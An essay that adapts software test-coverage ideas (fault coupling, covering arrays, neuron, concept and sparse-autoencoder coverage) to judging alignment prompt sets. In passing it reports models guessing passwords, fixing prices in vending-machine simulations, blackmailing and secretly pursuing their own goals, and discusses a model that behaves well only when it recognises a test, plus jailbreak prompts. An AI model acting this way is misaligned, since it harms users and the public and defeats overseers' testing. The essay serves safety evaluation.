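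A confounder is a separate cause that makes two other things rise together. If coverage and fault finding are less correlated among test suites of the same size, size may be a confounder. But the weaker correlation is equally consistent with developers writing more tests to increase coverage. It would also occur if careful developers wrote larger suites that had higher coverage and caught more faults. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

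Chen and colleagues also found a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a suite catches one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. If a share p of suites catch the fault, the largest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The limit is about 0.8 when half of the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In one real case, a pool of 6,068 tests contained 23 that caught the fault. A random tenth of the pool would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to 0.56. A researcher who used the standard labels would call even a perfect relationship "moderate".

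This trap does not explain the result of Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they measured the share of many mutants detected rather than a yes-or-no outcome. It matters more for rare misbehaviour. If only one prompt set in a thousand exposed a certain failure, the formula would give a limit of about 0.11, so researchers could easily dismiss a very good coverage measure as useless.

For their own comparison, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers had found and fixed in open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built test suites by picking tests at random, one at a time, and keeping only those that added coverage, or only those that killed another mutant. They repeated this 100 times and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size, which let them account for size without building suites to reach a target size.

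Both methods beat random selection. Until the suites reached full coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants. After that, coverage could no longer guide the selection, and switching to mutants gave the best results. The researchers also shrank suites that already caught a fault, keeping just enough tests to preserve full coverage or a full mutation score. Most suites reduced by mutation score could still catch the fault, while those reduced by coverage lost much of their ability to do so. Developers often trim near-duplicates from prompt sets, and this result suggests that a trimmed set can keep its full coverage score while losing the prompts that would have exposed a failure.

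I think the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues found that testers should use coverage to choose the next test when they have no better guide, but a manager who knows only that a finished suite has 90% coverage can't infer much about which faults it would catch.

### How closely a goal is tied to a fault

Chen and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a criterion asks for the right things. Each thing it asks for, such as a statement to run or a mutant to kill, is a test goal. The probabilistic coupling between a goal and a fault is the probability that a test catches the fault, given that it meets the goal:

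coupling = tests that meet the goal and catch the fault ÷ tests that meet the goal

If two tests run a line and one of them catches the fault, the coupling between that line and the fault is 0.5. For each fault, the researchers take the highest coupling of any goal on the list. Across the 231 faults, this figure was close to the actual chance that a suite meeting every goal would catch the fault. It was higher for mutants than for coverage goals.

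The same calculation would work for prompts. Suppose the fault is that an agent guesses a password, as Anthropic's models learned to do when their training environments opened on a login screen. A test set has eight prompts in which an agent uses a computer. Four include a login screen, two of those supply no password, and the model guesses in both. The goal "the agent uses a computer" has a coupling of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, "the agent sees a login screen" has 0.5, and "the agent sees a login screen and has no password" has 1. A test set could meet the broadest goal hundreds of times without exposing the fault.

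Coupling can only be measured for faults that are already known. It is also easy to inflate. A goal that only one prompt meets has a coupling of either 0 or 1, so among thousands of narrow goals one will probably score 1 by luck. A fairer test would choose the goals before looking at the failures, then measure coupling on failures found later.

### Later evidence, and tests written by models

Studies published since 2014 support a limited use of coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Bug reports are an imperfect measure, since a popular program probably attracts more of them. In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2025) warn that relying on statement coverage alone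 may mean detecting only 10% of faults. Mutation score does better. P. Zhang and colleagues compared several measures on real faults and found it among the best.

Tests written by language models are the closest software comparison to synthetic prompts. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the earlier work with 101,123 tests from 11 models. They gave the models one Java method at a time, from a set of 318 that had each contained a real bug. In one condition they provided the corrected method and checked whether the tests would have caught the bug. In the other they provided the method with the bug still in it.

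With corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings). Among suites from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Coverage was therefore useful for comparing models, but much less so for comparing suites from one model. The number of tests was only weakly related to the number of bugs caught, unlike in the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas random selection makes suites larger regardless of need.

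Coverage was a poor guide to fault finding in every comparison that used buggy code. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but the buggy version returned "false" when Java stored them as different types. A model given this code treated the bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required "false". The test raises coverage because it runs the faulty line, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug.

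A similar pattern appears in Python. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), model-written tests reached almost 100% line coverage, but their mutation scores varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.11, partly because coverage can't distinguish between suites when nearly all of them have the maximum score. Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31). A developer who judged a generator by the number of tests and their coverage would have learned very little about how well it finds faults.

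### What carries over to prompts, and what does not

Coverage is most dependable for finding gaps in a prompt set. If no prompt shows an unsupervised agent facing an irreversible action, the set cannot reveal how a model behaves in that situation, however good the other prompts are. A full coverage score shows only that the set includes at least one example of each item on a list, and its value depends on how closely the list is tied to real failures.

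Most criteria also give every item the same weight, so a branch that formats a date counts as much as one that shuts down a pump. Zhu, Hall and May describe work by Tsoukalas and colleagues that takes into account the harm a failure would do. If the tests have found no failures, the best division gives each kind of input a number of tests proportional to its share of use multiplied by the harm of failing on it. In the earlier example, where a rare situation made up 0.01% of use and 91% of expected harm, about 910 of every 1,000 tests should go to that situation. This needs the same uncertain estimates of harm as before, but even a rough estimate would move most of the tests away from ordinary use.

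The comparison with software becomes weaker when someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Testers call whatever determines the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. Coverage doesn't solve it, because a test can run a line of code without checking the result. The oracle for the deletion check is one sentence about approval, but the power-grid conversation has no oracle that simple. Using a model as the judge can repeat the mistake in the Java example. If a model writes both the scenario and the approved response, its errors can become the standard, and the prompt will still count towards coverage.

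A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. The deletion check always gives the same result for a given input, so one run is enough to test that input. A model may respond well 999 times and badly on the next, so one good response doesn't rule out a bad one to the same prompt.

The comparison with testing fails more seriously because training changes the model. Running a test leaves the program as it was, so adding a test to a suite can never reduce the number of faults the suite catches. One of Hong Zhu and Patrick Hall's axioms for measures of test adequacy is similar: a set of tests must score at least as high as any smaller set it contains. Training data has no such guarantee, as the login screens in Anthropic's training show. Another axiom holds that the more a program has been tested, the less a given set of tests can add. In training, one example may instead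 make another more useful. If two deletion scenarios differ only in whether the owner approved, a model may learn little from either one without the other.

A prompt has no statements or branches to count. Some researchers have measured neuron coverage instead, by counting the artificial neurons that inputs activate, but it is far from obvious that a neuron corresponds to anything a tester should care about. Testers can also count the requirements in a written specification. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that a language model writes from instructions.

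One of their examples asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the second rule. One ordinary test runs every statement in that version, so a test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the fault but adds no code coverage. The researchers' method asks a language model whether a test follows from the instructions, then asks again while steering the model's attention towards one requirement. If the model's confidence rises, the test counts as covering that requirement. Tests generated to cover requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults in two collections of programming problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to cover code.

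An alignment team could list the requirements of a constitution in the same way and check that its prompts exercise each one. This would reveal any principle the prompts missed, but the team would still not know which situations to test each principle in. A rule about respecting approval, for example, could apply to a shared calendar or to the controls of a dam.

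## Covering combinations of scenario factors

To find situations for testing a principle, a team can list the factors that vary between scenarios, such as the agent's role or the amount of oversight, and give each factor a few possible values. The team must also combine those values, as the deletion check shows. Its two tests used every value of both factors but missed the one combination that exposed the fault. Combinatorial testing can include such combinations without trying every possible scenario.

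### Every pair in 16 prompts

Suppose a team chooses five factors with four values each.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | Chat adviser | Coding agent | Office assistant | Power-grid controller |
| Temptation | Finish the task | Please the user | Make a profit | Avoid being replaced |
| Oversight | A person approves each step | A person reviews the work later | Software keeps a log | None |
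| Reversibility | Undone at once | Undone within a day | Undone at great cost | Permanent |
| Who is harmed | The user | The user's employer | Another individual | The public |

These make 4⁵ = 1,024 full scenarios. A t-way combination fixes the values of only t factors, so "no oversight and permanent harm" is a 2-way combination, or pair. With k factors of v values each, the number of t-way combinations is

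C(k,t) × v^t

where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors and 4² = 16 ways to fill in their values, which gives 160 pairs. There are also ten ways to choose three factors, with 4³ = 64 ways to fill them in, so there are 640 triples.

Every prompt has a value for all five factors, so it contains ten pairs of values. Sixteen prompts can cover all 160 pairs if no pair appears twice, as in the set below. Each cell is one prompt, and its digits give the values for oversight, reversibility and who is harmed, in that order.

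| | Finish the task | Please the user | Make a profit | Avoid being replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat adviser | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| Coding agent | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| Office assistant | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| Power-grid controller | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

A covering array is a set that contains every t-way combination at least once. These 16 prompts cover every pair but miss most triples. One prompt has a power-grid controller with no oversight (4-2-3), but the harm can be undone within a day, and another has a power-grid controller that could do permanent harm (2-4-1), but a person reviews its work. The only prompt with both permanent harm and no oversight is about a chat adviser. A model that behaved badly only as an unsupervised grid controller able to do permanent harm would therefore pass all 16 tests.

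| Factors combined | Number of combinations | Fewest prompts that cover them all | Share covered by the 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 160 | 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.6% |

Adding factors requires far fewer extra tests than raising t. The number of tests grows exponentially with t but only logarithmically with the number of factors, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one of its examples, 34 on-off settings have about 17 billion combinations, yet 33 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings.

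A team will want to exclude combinations that make no sense. For example, a chat adviser that can only talk may be unable to do permanent harm to the public unaided. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that, even for on-off factors, finding the smallest set of tests that covers every pair becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for prompts, since a set slightly larger than necessary takes little extra work.

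A developer who generates tens of thousands of prompts could write all 1,024 scenarios. Covering arrays are more useful when each test is a long simulation or when there are more factors. Ten factors with four values each produce over a million scenarios.

### How a skewed generator loses a combination

A generator that isn't given scenarios won't use the factor values evenly. Suppose "no oversight", "permanent" and "the public" each appear independently in 2% of its prompts. Any two appear together in 0.02² = 0.04% of prompts, or four in 10,000. All three appear together in 0.02³ = 0.0008%, or eight per million. A set of 10,000 prompts would have about 200 examples of each value and would very probably include every pair, but would have only an 8% chance of including a prompt with all three.

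The values may not be independent. A request for stories about disasters would make them occur together more often, while a rewriting step that softens extreme scenarios would make this rarer. A developer can control how often they occur together by having a program choose the values before the model writes the prompt. If the program gives every value an equal chance, this triple appears in one prompt in 64.

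Someone still has to check that the finished prompt contains the chosen values, because the model may omit them or remove them when editing. A second model can label the prompts, but even a low error rate matters when a combination is so rare. If the labelling model wrongly labelled one prompt in 1,000 as containing the triple, the skewed set of 10,000 would seem to have about ten examples when it probably had none.

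Labels also let a team measure the coverage of a set that nobody designed as a covering array. The set's t-way coverage is the fraction of all possible t-way combinations that it contains. In a small example from Kuhn in *Assured Autonomy*, four tests of four on-off variables contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, a coverage of 79%.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted this measure to compare two datasets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the comparison formally. If A is the training data and B is the test data, then

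difference = t-way combinations in B but not in A ÷ t-way combinations in B

A difference of 0 means the training data contains every combination in the test data, and 1 means it contains none of them.

Kuhn illustrates the measure with two sets of satellite images that researchers used to train models to recognise aeroplanes. There were 21,151 images from southern California and 10,849 from northern California. The model trained on the southern images did worse when applied to the northern ones, but the model trained on the northern images did not lose performance on the southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three possible values each. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12% never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. The northern set, though smaller, therefore covered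 a larger share of the other set's pairs, which fits the result. This is only one comparison, however, and the two regions may have differed in other ways that affected the models.

An alignment team could use the difference to compare training prompts with records of real use. It should be low, because a high figure means that users bring combinations the training lacked. The team could also use it to check that a test of generalisation differs enough from the training prompts, since a low figure means that the test mostly repeats combinations from training.

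### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must hold together before a failure appears. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) and compared them with earlier work on recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later compared these figures with those for network-security software. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed at most a given number of conditions.

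| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and most needed one or two. Covering all pairs of conditions would still have missed 38% of the network-security failures, so NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes pairs as insufficient for critical software. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

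Serious failures can have simple triggers. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. They also describe how a single zero in a database field disabled the network of a US warship, the *Yorktown*. A team that searches only for complex combinations of factors could miss simple triggers like these.

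The figures are biased towards simple failures, because someone had to notice each failure and record its cause. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needed eight conditions would rarely occur and be hard to reproduce, so it might never be recorded. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and that testers cannot know in advance how many conditions they need to combine.

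Some bugs, called "Mandelbugs", also depend on indirect factors. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, by Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), suggests that more conditions are needed to trigger them than ordinary bugs. Combinatorial testing can find them only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

There seems to be no comparable table for alignment failures. Some known cases are simple. Password guessing by Anthropic's models, for example, needed only two conditions, a login screen and no password. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied several factors across 400 scenarios and found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal had the greatest effect on whether it secretly pursued its own ends. The effect of oversight differed between models.

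Other alignment failures may require more conditions to occur together than software bugs do. Most decisions in a program depend on very few variables. In a sample of 7,685 branching expressions from aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved at most three. In a language model, any detail of a long conversation might affect the reply. The combinatorial argument also holds only if a bad combination causes a failure every time it occurs, but a model's replies vary from run to run. A team therefore needs many prompts for each pair or triple, with different details, and several runs of each prompt.

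### Balance, search and what small suites miss

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) applied a coverage matrix to safety prompts. They criticised existing datasets as unbalanced and out of date. One, for example, had 839 entries about drugs but mentioned fentanyl only once. The researchers chose 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and financial crime, six writing styles, such as slang and role-play, and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. A model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, 1,260 in all. The tool can also use a subset of the combinations that covers only pairs or triples.

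In tests of seven models, prompts generated by *ASTRAL* produced roughly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from an older dataset. For five of the models, at least two of its three versions more than doubled the count. For the other two, the best version raised it by 22% and 31%. Balance between categories can't explain the increase, because Ugarte and colleagues also took equal numbers of prompts from each category of the older dataset. But they also gave the generator examples of prompts that had already produced unsafe answers, and in one version let it search the news, which may explain the increase. Web search alone raised the failures of one model, Llama 2, from 21 to 54. The experiment supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the benefit of covering combinations.

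A full matrix soon becomes too large to test. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight factors with five values each have over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Their system searches for failures instead of testing every combination. It begins with random combinations, scores the model's responses, and keeps the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. It then swaps values between those prompts, changes a few values at random, and repeats. On average it found 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with, which included *ASTRAL*.

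Search works when some responses are slightly bad, because their scores can guide it towards worse ones. If a model behaves perfectly until three particular conditions occur together, the scores can't guide the search towards that combination. A covering array of triples would include it anyway. A team with a large enough budget could run the array first, then search around any failures it finds.

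*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about small suites. Wan and Wang gave models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. Every question had 20 versions with only the photograph damaged, 20 with only the text damaged, and 400 with both. Because Wan and Wang tested the models on every version, they could calculate exactly what a smaller suite would have missed.

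In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred and when the text had mild character errors, but answered "brown" when both were present. Two Qwen models gave a wrong answer under at least one combination for 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly in all 40 single-damage tests. These failures made up less than 0.6% of the models' responses to combined damage, so an average score would have hidden them. Testing the 25 maximum-strength combinations also missed some failures. Of the questions the models answered correctly in those tests too, they got 11% and 14% wrong under some weaker combination.

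Wan and Wang then compared ways to use 25 further tests on each question. The table shows how many of the vulnerable questions each method would have found.

| Way of choosing 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays of pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had caught other models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays covered every pair of values among four factors: the type and strength of image damage, and the type and strength of text damage. They did better than random choice, but even the best of 64 arrays did worse than simply testing the strongest damage first. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the underlying point that covering arrays in deep learning ensure variety but do not predict how factors interact to change a model's behaviour.

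These were small models making mistakes about photographs, so the percentages may not apply to alignment failures in larger models. The result is still worrying for anyone who tests factors one at a time. Content that is not on the list of factors also matters, since the same combination of damage caused failures on some questions but not on others. Past failures were the best guide to where new models would fail, but a developer has no past failures to use for a situation that has never arisen.

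### Coverage-driven alignment

In 2026 Yoav Hollander of Foretellix, a company that tests self-driving software, proposed a way to combine coverage with what developers learn from failures. His essay, *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, adapts coverage-driven verification, a method he helped originate and that engineers use for computer chips and self-driving cars. He calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result", so it should be judged as a plan.

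The plan begins with a map. A team picks factors such as the type of temptation, the agent's role and the severity, then crosses two of them at a time. Each combination is a bucket, and the remaining factors vary at random within it. For each bucket the team records how much testing it has had, relative to a target, and how often the model failed. Hollander gives three invented entries:

| Agent's role | Temptation | Failure rate | Testing done, as a share of the target |
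|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The two figures have to be read together. If the target for each bucket were 1,000 tests, the AI chief executive would have had 230 tests and failed about once, so its low failure rate would be weak evidence of safety. The AI researcher would have had 950 tests and failed about 49 times, so it would clearly need more training.

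Hollander then describes a loop:

1. Write a few training stories for each bucket and train on them.
2. Test the model in simulations and record the results by bucket.
3. Where it fails, vary the details of the failing scenario to find how far the problem extends, then train on the whole area.
4. Carry out the reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may weaken the earlier training, and test every bucket again.
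5. Fix any new problems, if necessary by returning to the model from before step 4 and repeating that training.
6. Decide whether to release the model, restrict its use or hold it back.

The team revises the map as it learns. If two factors interact strongly, the team adds more of their combinations. If the failures under "profit" differ between quick gains and long-term ones, the team splits that value in two. The team can also run more tests in buckets where more is at stake. When testers suspect two small areas, an earlier post from Foretellix (2016) suggests giving each area 30% of a limited number of tests and spreading the other 40% over everything else, in case the suspicion is wrong.

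Unlike ordinary t-way coverage, such a map can give combinations different weights. It also connects testing with training, because the same map is used to choose which stories to write next. But the failure rates depend on automated checks, and Hollander admits that these are hard to write when the offence is a matter of degree, as when an executive conceals too much from the board.

A reader named David objected that the method is mostly unnecessary if a developer aims to give a model good character, as Anthropic does. He argued that chief executives do not become more ethical through experience, so working through a long list of situations should not make a model more ethical either. He made an exception for using the method to check whether later reinforcement learning had damaged the model's character.

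Hollander replied that the purpose is to find out where the character training worked and where it failed unnoticed. An instruction to have good character does not mention price-fixing, or a rule that changes halfway through a campaign. He argued that the more a developer relies on character, the more situations go unexamined.

The reply is convincing for testing but less so for training. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail without writing stories specifically about it. This supports David's view that a developer need not write stories for every bucket, though it leaves open how far one kind of situation can substitute for another. Without a test for blackmail, however, the team would not have known that some remained. A developer who relies on character still needs varied tests, and a map is a reasonable way to choose them.

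### Unlisted factors, endless factors and adversaries

A count of combinations leaves out any factor that the team forgot. Suppose the five-factor example needed a sixth factor, the number of other AI agents involved, with four possible values. If every prompt had only one other agent, a set with all 1,024 original scenarios would cover every combination the team listed but only a quarter of the 4,096 possible ones. Hollander calls failures in such areas "spec bugs" because the specification omitted them, and he thinks they are often the most dangerous. One of his examples is an AI chief executive that quietly fixes prices with a competitor. Models running simulated vending-machine businesses have already done this.

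Random variation within each bucket may reveal a missing factor. This works less well when a language model supplies the variation, because the model may never produce a scenario with a second agent. Hollander suggests looking for factors in antitrust cases and governance scandals, as engineers of self-driving cars do in accident reports, and recording which buckets users reach after release. Anyone who suspects that a factor is missing can also add it to a temporary copy of the map, test it and discard it if the test finds nothing. Researchers could also look for factors inside the model instead of asking people to list them, and *RACC* (2026) already counts pairs of internal concepts.

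A team can also have too many factors. Every prompt in a covering array needs a value for every factor, and a scenario that has to satisfy 50 requirements will probably read like a puzzle. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of tests, which grows slowly as factors are added. For broad roles, the list of factors may have no natural end. An AI chief executive might run a restaurant or a shipping line, and each business has its own temptations, rules and victims. Hollander considers this perhaps the hardest problem. He suggests building a separate map for each kind of business, organising the map by how harm occurs, or sampling businesses at random, but does not claim that any of these would be enough.

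Failure rates are also a poor measure of risk when someone is looking for the worst case. If a model fails in exactly one of the 1,024 scenarios and users reach them all equally often, fewer than one use in 1,000 goes wrong, but an attacker who finds that scenario can use it every time. Hollander therefore expects the method to help more with safety, where failures are accidental, than with security, where an opponent causes them.

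A misaligned model could itself be such an opponent, behaving well whenever it recognises a test and badly in real use. Every bucket would then show a low failure rate. Hollander proposes varying the timing, the software environment and other clues so that the model can't easily tell tests from real use. He also proposes testing at several points during reinforcement learning to catch a change early. He concedes that this would not work against a model that was already misaligned and capable enough to work out that a scenario was artificial.

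## Measuring coverage inside the model

A language model distinguishes between far more situations than anyone could list as scenario factors, and its internal state while it reads a prompt reflects many of those distinctions. Some researchers therefore judge a prompt set by the internal states it produces in the model. If text about medical doses produces a recognisable internal state, and no prompt in the set produces that state, the set probably doesn't cover medical doses, even if nobody listed them as a factor.

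### Counting neurons

The idea comes from testing image classifiers and other neural networks, which consist of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Code coverage reveals almost nothing about such a network, because every input runs much the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

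*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a version of statement coverage, and counts a neuron as active when its value is positive. Other versions set a higher threshold. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so there seemed to be plenty left to test.

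Doubts about neuron coverage soon followed. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage had reached 100%. The figures differ so much partly because neuron coverage depends on the network. In 2020 Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues raised their doubts in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* The argument has continued with *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of one of the later criteria.

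Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that most existing criteria were unworkable at the scale of language models. Some require knowing every neuron's normal range across all the training data, and others compare each test with all of that data. Storing the internal states for 8,000 prompts, equal to 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. At that rate, the full data would need 2.6 million terabytes.

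Five criteria remained: ordinary neuron coverage, two based on which neurons were most active, one that counted clusters of similar activations, and one that measured how activations were distributed within each layer. The last worked only if testers didn't first fit it to the training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested these criteria with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. In one small Llama model, the internal states for ordinary requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed separate groups by the last layers. A classifier using neuron activations distinguished ordinary prompts from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%. The internal state therefore contains relevant information, but telling two kinds of prompt apart is much easier than deciding whether a set of prompts contains enough kinds.

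### From neurons to concepts

The researchers behind *RACC* argue that most neurons have little to do with safety, so counting them all adds noise. Their method counts a small number of safety concepts instead:

1. Take 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of an existing safety benchmark. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record a hidden state, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.
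3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 100 hidden states differ most. Keep the first 64 directions and treat each one as a concept.
4. For each prompt in the set under test, calculate how far its hidden state lies along each direction.

The activation of concept j for prompt x is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, and v_j is the direction. The method needs no labels for the concepts, unlike an activation probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect something such as a high-stakes situation. When the researchers looked at the prompts with the highest scores on five of the directions, they found deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

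Two of the method's six measures are

single-concept coverage = concepts with f_j(x) > 5 for at least one prompt ÷ 64

pairwise coverage = pairs of concepts that both exceed 2.5 in the same prompt ÷ 2,016

The second measure is pairwise coverage, as in the last section, but with internal concepts in place of scenario factors. The 64 concepts form 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs. A prompt that activates 24 concepts at once covers 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 of these pairs, or about 14%.

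To test whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers started with prompts from SorryBench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harmful request, and added various others. The table shows the average rise in coverage across three small models.

| Prompts added | Average of the five neuron criteria | Average of RACC's six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | +21.56% | +0.76% |
| Paraphrases of harmful prompts | +7.77% | +1.74% |
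| More harmful prompts | +8.75% | +5.82% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | +9.60% | +7.67% |

Adding harmless requests to a safety test raised its coverage under the neuron criteria more than any other addition. Most of the increase came from the criteria that tracked the most active neurons or counted clusters. Ordinary neuron coverage hardly changed, because the original prompts already activated 99% of the neurons. RACC's measures barely increased with harmless requests and increased only a little with paraphrases.

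RACC also helped to choose tests. The researchers mixed successful jailbreaks with failed ones in a pool that was 70% failures, then used each method to rank the prompts. By the halfway point, the RACC rankings had selected between 110 and 115 successful prompts on average, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. This is better evidence than the table because it connects coverage with misbehaviour, but it concerns only one familiar kind of misbehaviour, in models with no more than 13 billion parameters.

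### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder gives a much finer picture of a model's internal state than sixty-four directions can. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

If x is the hidden state and W the dictionary, a simple version computes

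z = ReLU(xW), then x̂ = zWᵀ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version that keeps only the 20 most active features for each piece of text. Its dictionary had 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Training the dictionary took about four and a half hours on four high-end graphics processors, which is cheap for an AI developer.

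Features have no labels after training, so Li and colleagues collected the ten short passages that activated each feature most and asked GPT-4o mini to summarise what they had in common. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob, another to cheating in exams, and a third merely to the word "According". GPT-4o mini also judged which features were relevant to the task. Two people checked a sample of the features it had judged relevant to detecting toxic requests and agreed that 84% were relevant.

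### Writing prompts for missing features

Li and colleagues compare the features that appear in a synthetic dataset with those in a reference dataset that represents the task. Their measure is

feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the synthetic data ÷ relevant features active in the reference data

A feature counts as active if at least one example pushes it above a threshold. For each relevant feature that the starting data lacks, a language model writes a few examples from the feature's description. The system picks one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then shows both to the model as a guide for writing more. The system keeps only the new examples that push the feature above the threshold.

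In the main experiment, the team trained a classifier to recognise toxic requests. They found 214 missing features, kept 200 synthetic examples, and tested the classifier on 2,853 real user requests, of which 7.33% were toxic. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 7% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
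| Baseline without the extra synthetic data | 39.0% |
| Examples written for clusters of similar hidden states | 45.6% |
| Examples written for random features | 50.6% |
| Best competing method | 58.8% |
| Examples written for missing features | 62.6% |

The gap between missing features and random ones suggests that the choice of features matters. The lead over the best competing method is less certain, because both scores varied by about four points between runs.

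Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and this score across synthetic datasets. This is much stronger than for simple measures of variety, such as the number of distinct words or word pairs, which correlated negatively with the score. But the team compared only eight ways of making synthetic data, so the correlation probably rests on about eight points. If those points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.99. One of the methods was designed to raise feature coverage, which may have strengthened the relationship. In the other tasks the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.88.

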